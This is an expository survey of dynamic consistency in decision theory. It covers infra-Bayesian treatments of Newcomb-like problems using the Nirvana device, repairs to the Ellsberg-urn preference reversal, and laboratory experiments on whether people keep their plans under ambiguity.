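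In counterfactual mugging, the off-branch term b makes paying the better choice. To keep utilities between 0 and 1, let losing $100 count as 0 and gaining $10,000 as 1, so no change counts as about 0.01. Tails has a probability of one half under both policies, so leaving the measures unnormalised favours neither. After tails, the on-branch value is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for paying and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for refusing. But under the policy of paying, the agent would have received $10,000 on heads, so b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

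| | Value on this branch | Off-branch term b | Total before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, pay | 0.396 | 0 | 0.396 |
| Hitchhiker, refuse | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Counterfactual mugging, pay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging, refuse | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

### The Nirvana device

An ordinary environment responds to the actions an agent takes, but not to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Appel thinks practical algorithms would be much easier to develop for ordinary environments, so the series shows how to replace an environment that responds to the agent's policy with a set of ordinary ones.

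For each policy the agent might have, the set contains an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy. If the agent acts against the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward. The agent scores its policies by their worst case, so it ignores every environment in which it would reach Nirvana. That leaves the environments where the prediction matches the policy, or where the agent never gets a chance to contradict the prediction.

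In Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take that box alone. A second, transparent box always holds $1,000. The set contains one environment for each prediction.

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed at one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Prediction fixed at both | Nirvana | $1,000 |
| Worst case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

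The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the top-right entry would be $1,001,000 and the bottom-left entry would be $0. The worst case would then be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

Giving mispredictions infinite utility works only if the agent scores policies by their worst case. An agent that scored policies by their best case would need to treat mispredictions as infinitely bad. If a worst-case agent did the same, it would expect to be mispredicted whatever it chose, and would be indifferent between all its policies.

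With infinite reward, the device also requires deterministic policies. If the agent tossed its own coin to choose between one box and both, it would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, and so of reaching Nirvana in every environment. The series instead treats a coin as part of the environment. The agent makes a definite choice to consult it, and the theory doesn't depend on the coin being fair or the predictor being unable to foresee the result.

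The infra-Bayesian agent differs from an evidential decision theorist who gives no credence to wrong predictions. The two make the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but after tails in counterfactual mugging, the infra-Bayesian agent pays and the evidential one refuses.

### Predictions the agent can prove wrong

Nirvana removes a wrong prediction only if the agent has some chance of contradicting it. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* distinguishes three ways an agent can represent a problem.

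- In acausal form, the agent has a set of possible distributions over histories for each policy. Apart from technical conditions such as continuity, the sets for different policies need not be related.
- In causal form, every distribution comes from an ordinary environment that responds only to the agent's actions. These environments may contain Nirvana.
- In pseudocausal form, there is no Nirvana, but the sets must meet a further condition. Suppose a distribution is possible under one policy, and a second policy would take the same actions in every history to which the distribution gives positive probability. The distribution must then be possible under the second policy as well.

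The agent can translate any pseudocausal problem into causal form by adding Nirvana, without changing any policy's score. If a problem meets only the acausal conditions, the same translation may change which policy is best.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The first box always holds $1. A perfect predictor puts $100 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policies therefore take only the second box when it is full.

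One policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. The predictor fills the box, so this policy earns $100. An agent that always takes both finds the box empty and earns $1. The first policy also requires taking both when the box is empty, so the pseudocausal condition requires the agent to treat the history of seeing an empty box and taking both as possible under that policy too.

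| Policy | Actual payoff | Worst case after the condition adds histories |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $100 | $1 |
| One box in either case | $100 | $0 |
| Both boxes in either case | $1 | $1 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $0 |

When the agent sees that the box is full, it now has no reason to take only that box. The Nirvana device leads to the same result. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent always takes both boxes, it leaves the box empty, so the agent can never disprove the prediction by taking only the full box.

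The next table shows how likely an agent with the best policy is to reach a point where it can refute the opposite prediction. It includes two new problems. The first is a variant of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor leaves the box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The second is XOR blackmail, in which a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites that would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not.

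| Problem | Wrong prediction | Chance of refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Agent takes both boxes | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Agent refuses after tails | 0.5 |
| XOR blackmail | Owner pays on receiving the letter | 0.99 |
| Transparent Newcomb, empty-box version | Agent takes both if the box is empty | 1 |
| Transparent Newcomb, full-box version, perfect predictor | Agent takes both if the box is full | 0 |
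| Hitchhiker, 99 per cent accurate driver | Agent refuses in the city | 0.01 |
| Hitchhiker, perfect driver | Agent refuses in the city | 0 |

In XOR blackmail, the expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a policy of paying and $10,000 for a policy of refusing. If the blackmailer wrongly expects the owner to pay, the owner receives the letter whenever there are no termites, and can prove the prediction wrong by refusing.

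Perfect predictors cause no difficulty when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as when the agent takes only the empty box in the empty-box version. The translation fails when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, as a rescued hitchhiker does by paying. A predictor who wrongly expects the agent to refuse that loss keeps the agent out of the good situation.

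### How large the chance must be

If Nirvana's reward is infinite, any positive chance of refuting a prediction is enough. But an infinite reward on a lost branch cannot go into b, which complicates the theory. Giving Nirvana the highest ordinary utility instead fits the theory of learning better but represents fewer decision problems correctly.

Appel illustrates the difference with the 99 per cent accurate driver. Let N be the utility of Nirvana. After "I am alive", the two policies have the following values before rescaling.

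| | Driver predicted payment | Driver predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, as in the original calculation. If N is 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01. The agent still pays, but for the wrong reason, because the worst case now involves a driver who predicted refusal. If surviving without paying were also worth 1, both policies would score 0.01 and the agent would be indifferent. With a perfect driver, both entries in the right-hand column are 0, so even an infinitely good Nirvana would not give the agent a reason to pay.

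*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces Nirvana with missing probability. When the agent acts against a prediction, the history ends in a contradiction and its probability disappears. The agent minimises its highest expected loss, with losses between 0 and 1, so a history whose probability disappears counts the same as one with a loss of 0, the best possible outcome.

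In counterfactual mugging, gaining $10,000 has a loss of 0, no change has a loss of about 0.99, and paying $100 has a loss of 1. If the agent would pay and Omega predicts this, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If Omega wrongly expects it to refuse, heads contributes 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 and tails contributes nothing, because paying contradicts the prediction. The worst case for paying is therefore 0.5. If the agent would refuse, the expected loss is 0.99 if Omega predicts this and 0 if Omega does not, so the worst case is 0.99. The agent pays because paying has the lower worst-case loss.

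*Formalizing Newcombian problems* also considers agents that face the same problem many times, since repetition can make up for a small chance of refuting a prediction. Suppose that in transparent Newcomb, when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, it fills the large box by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. In a single round, an agent that finds the large box full is indifferent between taking one box and taking both. But if the predictor is wrong about the agent in every round, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of refuting it within 100 rounds and a more than 99 per cent chance within 500. As the number of rounds grows, repeated misprediction contributes less and less to the expected loss, and eventually the agent does better to take only the large box when it is full.

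More generally, if a problem is pseudocausal, policies that are optimal for the translated version over a long enough run are also optimal for the original. Under the slightly different definition used here, a problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy such that any other policy that behaves identically in every history the other policy can lead to is also a best policy. Always taking both boxes violates this condition in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, because it matches the best policy in every history it leads to but earns far less.

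In *Formalizing Newcombian problems*, the infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy, at least in the long run, for every problem except this one. Causal decision theory recommends the wrong choice in Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory does so in XOR blackmail, and both do in counterfactual mugging.

### Perfect predictors

The simplest way to handle a perfect predictor is to leave the problem in acausal form. The agent then has the right distribution for each policy and chooses correctly, but it cannot treat its belief as a set of ordinary environments.

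*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes two ways to recover such a set. One lets the agent occasionally act against its intentions. Suppose a coin sometimes reverses the agent's intended action, and the predictor foresees the coin's result but may be wrong about the intention. If the predictor believes that the agent intends to take both boxes when the large one is full, it normally leaves that box empty. But when the coin will reverse the action, the predictor expects the agent to take one box, so it fills the large one. The agent sees the full box and intends to take it alone, but the coin makes it take both, which refutes the prediction.

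The other repair treats some histories as possible even though their probability is zero. In transparent Newcomb, suppose an agent takes one box when it is full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both. If the predictor has any positive probability of filling the box by mistake, the agent has some chance of Nirvana, so this environment has infinite value. If that probability is exactly zero, the value drops to $1. To avoid this jump, the theory labels Nirvana as possible and assigns it an infinitesimal probability, which keeps the value infinite. The agent can translate any acausal problem this way.

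Both repairs change the problem so that a wrong prediction has consequences the agent could observe. In the original problem, a perfect predictor leaves no such consequences to observe.

### Later versions and a dispute about logic

Appel later called this treatment of belief functions somewhat embarrassing, because it relied on too much technical machinery and too many special devices. The main results on consistency, translation and UDT still held. In the newer version, Appel begins with beliefs about complete histories of the world, including the agent's own actions. Converting these into beliefs about what would follow from each policy produces Nirvana, so it no longer has to be assumed separately.

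*Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3* gives the resulting rules for moving from one state to the next. Each state records the actions and observations to come. If the agent takes an action other than the recorded one, it moves to Nirvana and stays there.

The newer version also distinguishes the three forms by what a state must contain. In acausal form, a state contains the agent's policy as well as a history, so events can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In causal form, it contains an environment that responds to the agent's actions. In pseudocausal form, it contains only a history. The agent can make a history impossible by acting differently within it, but cannot affect a history in which it never gets the chance to act differently.

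One critic argued that the theory therefore concerns the statistics of environments and not their inner workings. On this view, handling transparent Newcomb properly would require the right account of uncertainty about logical facts, such as what a program will output.

Kosoy disagreed, because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis reflects the structure of the problem, including how predictions depend on the policy. She expects that how much experience an agent needs will depend on the complexity of that structure. An agent that treated the environment as a black box and relied on trial and error would need much more experience.

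The critic replied that the theory cannot handle transparent Newcomb without artificial changes, and took this as a sign that the agent looks for actions that do well across a distribution rather than for what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy accepted that this was partly true, because the agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and cannot simply be a system of logical relationships given in advance.

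Her reply explains why the theory has this limit but does not remove it. Suppose an agent facing transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor assumes the box will be empty whatever its policy. It can find the box empty, take both boxes, and never observe anything that contradicts its assumption. To see what it would gain by changing its policy, it must already know how the prediction depends on what it would do with a full box. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* acknowledges that all its examples similarly assume the agent starts with the correct description of the problem.

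## Repairs that do not store off-branch value

An agent can deal with a reversed ranking without carrying forward the value of the branches it has lost. It can plan around the reversal, stick to its plan anyway, start with beliefs that rule the reversal out, or update its beliefs in a way that prevents it.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, is a convenient test. If yellow pays 1 whether the agent bets on red or black, the maxmin agent plans to bet on black but prefers red once it learns that the ball is not yellow.

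### Consistent planning

A consistent planner, or sophisticated agent, works backwards from the last choice, rejects every plan it will not want to carry out, and picks the best of the rest.

Lotito illustrates the method with an example from Hammond (1976). A man would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. But he knows that once he starts, he will prefer to go on. If he ignored this, he would start and become an addict. As a consistent planner, he rejects the plan of stopping later, compares addiction with abstinence, and abstains.

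In the urn example, a consistent planner plans to bet on red and does so, although its ranking of the two bets still reverses. Because it foresees the reversal, it also refuses the broker's first offer to swap one policy for the other for a fee of 0.1, and so avoids a sure loss.

The drawback is that the agent ends up with a policy that scores 1/3 when another scores 2/3, so it would give up as much as 1/3 to commit in advance or avoid the announcement.

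Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and later economists often treated consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves. Siniscalchi shows that the game is unnecessary, because we can infer what the agent expects to do from its preferences before the draw. Suppose it can choose between a tree that lets it bet on either colour later, one that allows only red, and one that allows only black. A consistent planner is indifferent between the first two and prefers the third. It values being committed to black but not being free to choose it, so it must expect to choose red.

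This account works for any decision rule and any way of updating. If the agent will be indifferent at the later choice, consistent planning breaks the tie using the agent's earlier ranking. Siniscalchi assumes this separately because a stronger axiom that also covered ties would bring back a form of separability and rule out Ellsberg's preferences.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as an alternative in 1990. A resolute agent chooses a plan based on its first evaluation and then follows it, so the man with the drug starts taking it, stops as planned, and gets the outcome he wanted most. In the urn example, the agent bets on black.

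A resolute agent never does worse than a consistent planner by its own initial ranking, because it can choose from all the plans, not only those its later self would favour. It avoids the sure loss differently from the planner, by paying the broker 0.1 to exchange the red policy for the black one and then refusing to exchange it back. If the ball is black, it gets 0.9, whereas it would have got nothing without trading. It is worse off for having traded only if the ball is red or yellow.

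Something must make a resolute agent's later self follow the plan. The agent might bet on black through strength of will while still preferring red. Or the plan might change what the agent wants, so that having planned to bet on black gives it a reason to prefer black, and its later ranking no longer conflicts with the plan. A binding contract would also work, but a consistent planner could use one too, so resoluteness would add nothing.

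An agent that is unsure of its resolve has to allow for failure. Suppose that, whatever the colour of the ball, it will keep to the black bet with probability s and otherwise switch to red. The worst urn is then the one with 60 black balls, and the plan scores (1 + s)/3. If the agent could instead take a safe option that scores 1/2, it should rely on its resolve only if s is above 1/2. The man with the drug takes a greater risk, because if his resolve fails he gets the worst of the three outcomes.

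### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep consequentialism and let the agent condition every distribution in its set on what it learns. To prevent reversals, they restrict which sets it may start with.

Each distribution has a marginal, which gives the probabilities of what the agent will learn next (here, whether the ball is yellow), and conditionals, which give the probabilities of everything else after each possible observation. A set of distributions is rectangular if combining the marginal of any member with conditionals from any others always gives a distribution in the set.

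The urn's set of distributions is not rectangular. If there are k black balls, the probability of "not yellow" is (30 + k)/90 and the probability of red given "not yellow" is 30/(30 + k). Their product, the probability of red, is always 1/3. Combining the first probability for one value of k with the second for another gives a different product, so the resulting distribution does not fit the urn.

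| | Probability of "not yellow" | Probability of red given "not yellow" | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 60 black balls | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Marginal from the first, conditional from the second | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Marginal from the second, conditional from the first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest rectangular set containing the original one lets the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each vary freely between 1/3 and 1. The agent can now score a bet by combining its worst conditional value after "not yellow" with the worst marginal. That conditional value is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. If yellow pays 1 and "not yellow" has probability m, red is worth m/3 + (1 − m) and black is worth 1 − m. Both are lowest when m is 1.

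| | Original set, before | Rectangular set, before | Either set, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 0 | red 1/3, black 0 | red 1/9, black 0 | red 1/3, black 0 |
| Yellow pays 1 | red 1/3, black 2/3 | red 1/3, black 0 | red 1/3, black 0 |

The agent is consistent because the set combines every marginal with every conditional. A bet with a higher worst-case value after "not yellow" therefore also scores higher beforehand. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under their axioms, agents who follow maxmin at every point are dynamically consistent if and only if their sets are rectangular and they condition every distribution. The theorem requires each distribution to give every colour a positive probability, and their urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls. The rectangular set has the same effect there, where red scores 0.50 and black scores 0.44.

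The repair removes the conflict by changing the plan. The agent now prefers red from the start, so it no longer has the preferences that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain. It also values a bet on red alone at 1/9, although it knows that a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the reversal and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings with ambiguity.

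Elsewhere they defend rectangular sets by distinguishing the set of probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set it uses to rank policies. The second set can be larger because it also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards from later choices. Some problems need no enlargement. Suppose a price moves up or down each day, and the agent thinks the probability of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 but may change from day to day and depend on the last move. The set of laws the agent thinks possible is then already rectangular. It would not be if the agent thought the probability, still unknown within that range, was the same every day. The worst-case probability of winning a bet that two successive moves will differ is 0.40 if the daily probability can change and 0.48 if it is fixed.

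Rectangularity also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If someone were going to announce whether the ball was red, the urn's original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of the other balls. An agent that does not know which announcement to expect cannot tell which set to adopt.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) interprets each distribution as an expert's opinion. A government chooses the policy that all its experts favour, and if they disagree, it judges each policy by the opinion of the expert most pessimistic about it. To avoid later reversals, it adds experts who agree with the original group about what the government may learn and what would follow from each finding. The enlarged group corresponds to the smallest rectangular set. The government could also avoid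 reversals by listening to a single expert, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to choose one. But in the urn, their method adds an expert who thinks there are only 10 red balls, although all the original experts know there are 30.

### Choosing which distributions to update

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original preferences and instead let the agent discard some distributions when it updates. The agent updates in three steps.

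1. It finds the best plan under its original set.
2. It identifies the distributions under which this plan is at least as good as every available alternative with the same payoffs outside the observed event.
3. It conditions at least one of these on the observation. It may also keep other distributions, provided they value the plan at least as highly after the observation as that one does.

Several sets can meet these conditions, and the table uses the largest.

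| Payoff on yellow | Plan | Urns the agent keeps | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 0 to 30 black balls | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | Black | 30 to 60 black balls | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent carries out its plan in both cases, and after the announcement it has an ordinary set of probability distributions. But it selects those distributions because they support the plan. The news that the ball is not yellow is evidence for urns with more black balls, yet when yellow pays 0 the agent discards those urns. Hanany and Klibanoff note that one can see their rules as a form of rationalisation, in which updated preferences support earlier choices.

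The infra-Bayesian update reaches the same two bets by keeping every urn and storing what yellow would have paid. Both methods violate consequentialism, but the infra-Bayesian update preserves more of the original ranking. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent can toss a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on. Before the announcement, tossing the coin scores 1/2 and betting on black scores 2/3. With the stored term, both scores stay the same afterwards. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, both become 1/2, so the agent is indifferent between following its plan to bet on black and tossing the coin.

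Rules of their kind cannot avoid this weakness. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that an update cannot preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available plans if it always leaves the agent with ordinary maxmin preferences. They require only that the best plan remain among the best after the update. The infra-Bayesian update can preserve the whole ranking because the terms it stores give the agent preferences that are not ordinary maxmin.

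Their rules also depend on which options are available. In the table, an urn with exactly 30 black balls supports both plans, so an agent that always updated to that urn would be consistent. Adding an option that pays 0.6 whether the ball is red or black, similar to one that Hanany and Klibanoff call "Hedge", leaves the original plans best. But to keep betting on red, the agent must now give red a probability of at least 0.6 after the announcement, which requires an urn with at most 20 black balls. To keep betting on black, it needs an urn with at least 45, so no urn supports both plans.

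The plan alone does not determine the update. Suppose yellow pays 1/2 and the best plan pays 1 on red and 1/2 on black. The original score is one third of the red payoff plus two thirds of the black payoff, except that any black payoff above 1/2 adds nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to give up some of the red payoff for more on black. After the announcement, the yellow payoff is no longer in the calculation, so raising the black payoff becomes worthwhile again. If the agent can exchange red for black in either direction at one to one, it will keep the plan only if its worst urn has 30 black balls. If it can instead get a whole unit on black for half a unit on red, the worst urn must have 15. No single update preserves the plan in both problems.

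The infra-Bayesian agent needs to know the payoffs on the lost branch but not the other options on the present one. If the sure payment of 0.6 unexpectedly became available after the announcement, with yellow paying 1, the agent would score it at 0.6 and still bet on black, which it would score at 2/3. An agent using Hanany and Klibanoff's rules would have to recompute which distributions to keep.

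If the original set is rectangular for the coming observation, their largest updates keep every distribution, as Epstein and Schneider require. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other rules for ambiguity and to rules based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for calculating the updates under maxmin.

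### Testing minimax rules once the data arrive

Statisticians face a similar problem when, before collecting data, they choose a rule for acting on it. A rule's regret in a given state of the world is its expected shortfall from what one could have earned by knowing that state, and a minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret across all possible states. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) examines whether someone who chose such a rule would still want to follow it after seeing the data.

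Lim and Park cannot answer this by updating every possible prior. If each state gives the data positive probability, the updated set still contains every distribution over states, so the statistician learns nothing. They instead use a least favourable prior, which is Nature's equilibrium choice in a game where Nature picks probabilities for the states to make the shortfall as large as possible. The minimax rule maximises expected utility against this prior. By the argument of the cancellation proof, the action the rule prescribes also maximises expected utility after the statistician updates the prior.

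Every minimax rule with a least favourable prior therefore has some belief that would justify following it. Lim and Park propose checking whether a sensible person who had seen the data could hold that belief. This resembles Hanany and Klibanoff's search for distributions that support a plan. In Ellsberg's urn with yellow paying 1, the least favourable urns are those with at least 30 black balls, which are exactly the urns Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps. The two methods can differ in other problems, because a least favourable prior has to support the minimax rule as a whole.

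Their first application is a choice between two treatments after a trial that assigns each person to one of them by a fair coin flip. The minimax-regret rule adds the successes under the new treatment to the failures under the old one, and recommends the new treatment if the total is more than half the sample. Suppose 99 of 100 people succeed with the new treatment and 550 of 1,000 with the old one. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, just below half of 1,100, so the rule recommends the old treatment.

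Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior in this problem assigns probability to only one size of difference between the success rates, in either direction. With 1,100 people, that size is about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.02, so nobody who had seen the data could reasonably hold the belief that justifies the old treatment. The example is extreme, since fair coins would almost never divide people so unevenly, but the rule also conflicts with a conventional test in simulations with 1,000 people, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

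The second application uses two studies to decide whether to adopt a policy for a new population. The true effect in the new population may differ by up to 2 units from that in the first study and by up to 1 from that in the second. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the minimax-regret rule gives the first study no weight and adopts the policy only if the second estimate is at least 0. With estimates of 5 and −0.05, it rejects the policy. Yet the first estimate still indicates a benefit of 1.04 after subtracting 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference between populations.

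Lim and Park also use data from an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Researchers told half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home, then let each man choose between a cash bonus and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The information raised the share who signed up from 23.5 to 32 per cent. Lim and Park divide the men into overlapping subgroups and apply the minimax-regret rule to each. In 18 subgroups, the rule recommends withholding the information although a one-sided test favours providing it, at the 5 per cent level in two and at the 10 per cent level in the other 16.

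In one of these subgroups, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. The rule adds those 7 to the 15 men who neither received the information nor signed up. The total of 22 is less than half of 46, so the rule withholds the information. Because Lim and Park examined many overlapping subgroups, some of the significant results may be due to chance. In the more common type of conflict, the rule provided the information when the test did not find enough evidence, sometimes even when the estimated effect was negative.

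As an alternative, Lim and Park propose dynamically consistent minimax criteria. The statistician assigns probabilities to the possible data and chooses in advance a set of beliefs, such as a confidence interval, to use after each result. A rule's score is its worst case after each result, averaged over the possible data. If the statistician uses minimax regret after seeing the data, the criterion recommends the new treatment whenever its estimated effect is positive, and it agrees with the test in all 18 subgroups. It also adopts the policy in the example with two studies.

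These criteria are consistent by construction, because the statistician plans with the same standard they will use later. They are therefore a form of consistent planning, and their consistency does not show that the later standard is right. They also require the ranking to be separable across possible data, which Ellsberg's preferences are not. If yellow pays 1, and an agent gives "not yellow" a probability of 2/3 and then uses the worst conditional distribution, a bet on red would score 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/9 and a bet on black would score 1/3. The agent would therefore plan to bet on red, as would an agent with a rectangular set.

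### What each repair gives up

| Repair | Bet after "not yellow" if yellow pays 1 | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent planning | Red | The plan it ranks best, and sometimes free information |
| Resolute choice | Black | Acting on its present ranking, unless the plan changes it |
| Rectangular priors | Red | Its original preferences, and a set limited to the urns it thinks possible |
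| Hanany and Klibanoff's updating | Black | Updated beliefs that do not depend on its plan and options |
| Dynamically consistent minimax criteria | Red | The original worst-case guarantee, and the freedom to leave the data without probabilities |

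## Experiments on whether people keep their plans

Economists have tested whether people keep their plans by giving them choices like Ellsberg's urn problem, with real money at stake. In most of these experiments, people who depart from expected utility abandon their plans more often than they take an unrealised branch into account.

### Four questions about one urn

Comparing a plan with a later choice tests only dynamic consistency. To test consequentialism as well, an experimenter can offer the same later choice twice and change only the payoff on the branch that did not occur. For each payoff, the experimenter asks one question before the person learns which branch occurred and one after, for a total of four. A dynamically consistent person gives the same answer before and after for each payoff, and a consequentialist gives the same answer to both of the later questions.

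Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, asked these four questions about a bucket of 30 table-tennis balls. Ten were yellow, and the other 20 were blue or green in unknown proportion. In each question, subjects bet on yellow or blue to win €4. In two, green also paid €4 whichever colour they chose, and in the other two it paid nothing. One question of each kind asked which bet they would prefer if they learned that the drawn ball was not green.

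Ninety people took part in Mannheim in December 2008. Dominiak and colleagues excluded six who had no confidence in at least one of their choices, since they may have been indifferent. Of the remaining 84, 46 were ambiguity-averse. Without news, they bet on yellow when green paid nothing and on blue when green paid €4. Another 32 were ambiguity-neutral, meaning a single probability distribution could explain their bets. The other six were ambiguity-seeking. The table shows what the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects chose after "not green".

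| Bet if green would have paid nothing | Bet if green would have paid €4 | Dynamically consistent | Consequentialist | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Blue | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yellow | Yellow | No | Yes | 29 |
| Blue | Blue | No | Yes | 6 |
| Blue | Yellow | No | No | 5 |

An agent that stores off-branch expected utility would make the choices in the first row, as would an agent that follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rules. The largest group chose as a maxmin agent does when it conditions every distribution in its set. The choices of the six participants who bet on blue both times fit Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximum likelihood rule.

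Of the 84 subjects, 32 per cent were dynamically consistent and 77 per cent were consequentialist. Only part of this gap comes from the design, in which someone answering at random would pass the test of dynamic consistency one time in four and the test of consequentialism one time in two. Among the 52 subjects who were not ambiguity-neutral, 12 per cent were dynamically consistent, significantly fewer than random answers would produce, and 79 per cent were consequentialist, significantly more. Dominiak and colleagues reported the same pattern in the version they published in 2012, and found it was stronger among ambiguity-averse subjects.

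Of the 32 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21 satisfied both conditions. The other 11 bet like expected-utility maximisers when there was no news, but not when they considered what they would do after receiving news.

This design's main weakness is that subjects only imagined the news. Their first two bets were also not explicit plans for what to do after "not green". On Hill's account, a subject who thought of them as ordinary bets could answer differently later without abandoning any plan.

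### Explicit plans and real news

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, avoided both problems with 157 subjects in Rotterdam. They used a bag of 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. In each half, 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow. The subjects did not know how many were blue, but they knew the number was the same in both halves. Each subject chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour, possibly the same, if it was even. The person who drew the card then announced whether it was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again. A winning bet paid €10.

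Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins on exactly 67 cards, however many are blue. Betting on red in both cases wins on 66. An ambiguity-averse person should therefore plan to combine blue and yellow. But once the person learns that the card is odd, a bet on blue could win on between 1 and 67 of the 100 remaining possibilities, while a bet on red is certain to win on 33. A person who ignores what would have happened with an even card may now prefer red.

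To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared this last choice with a bet that had no earlier stage, on a separate bag of 100 cards, 33 of them red. This removed the unrealised branch instead of changing its payoff. The comparison works only if subjects thought the two bags were alike, even though different people had filled them.

Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, both figures were 21 per cent. Ambiguity-averse subjects were thus more likely to abandon their plans, but about as likely to let the lost branch influence them. The difference is clearest among those who planned to combine blue and yellow. After the announcement, 17 of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects with this plan switched to red and four kept to it, while two of the 20 ambiguity-neutral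 subjects with this plan switched to red.

The two experiments seem to disagree about how often people are dynamically consistent.

| Share of subjects | Dominiak and colleagues (2009) | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, all | 77% | 73% |
| Consequentialist, ambiguity-averse | 76% | 74% |
| Dynamically consistent, all | 32% | 66% |
| Dynamically consistent, ambiguity-averse | 13% | 53% |

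Most of the disagreement comes from 43 people in Rotterdam who planned to bet on red in both cases. They gave up one winning card, which cost them 5 cents on average. They may have chosen red because it is easier to see that red avoids ambiguity than that blue and yellow together do. The announcement gave them no reason to change their bet. If these 43 do not count as dynamically consistent, the Rotterdam figures fall to 39 per cent overall and 18 per cent among the ambiguity-averse.

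The overall figure for consequentialism in Rotterdam also depends on a scoring decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues counted 17 people who switched between blue and yellow as consequentialist, because they may have been indifferent between the two colours. Without them, the figure would be 62 per cent, slightly below the 66 per cent for dynamic consistency. The scoring decision does not affect the result for ambiguity-averse subjects, all of whom had chosen red from the separate bag.

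### Gambles with known probabilities

Similar experiments with known probabilities mostly use the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would prefer the same prize in both.

The problem becomes dynamic if a person has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice between £30 and the gamble, and otherwise gets nothing. Someone who shows the common-ratio effect would plan to gamble but, on reaching the choice, would take the £30 if they ignored the earlier risk of getting nothing.

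*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested four principles that cannot all hold for someone who shows the common ratio effect. Different groups faced different versions of the problem, with real money at stake. Subjects violated timing independence, a principle close to dynamic consistency, which requires people to choose the same way whether they must commit before a chance event or can choose after it. Another of the four, which the paper calls separability, corresponds to consequentialism. According to a later review of this experiment and two others from 2000 and 2001, all three found stronger evidence against other principles than against separability.

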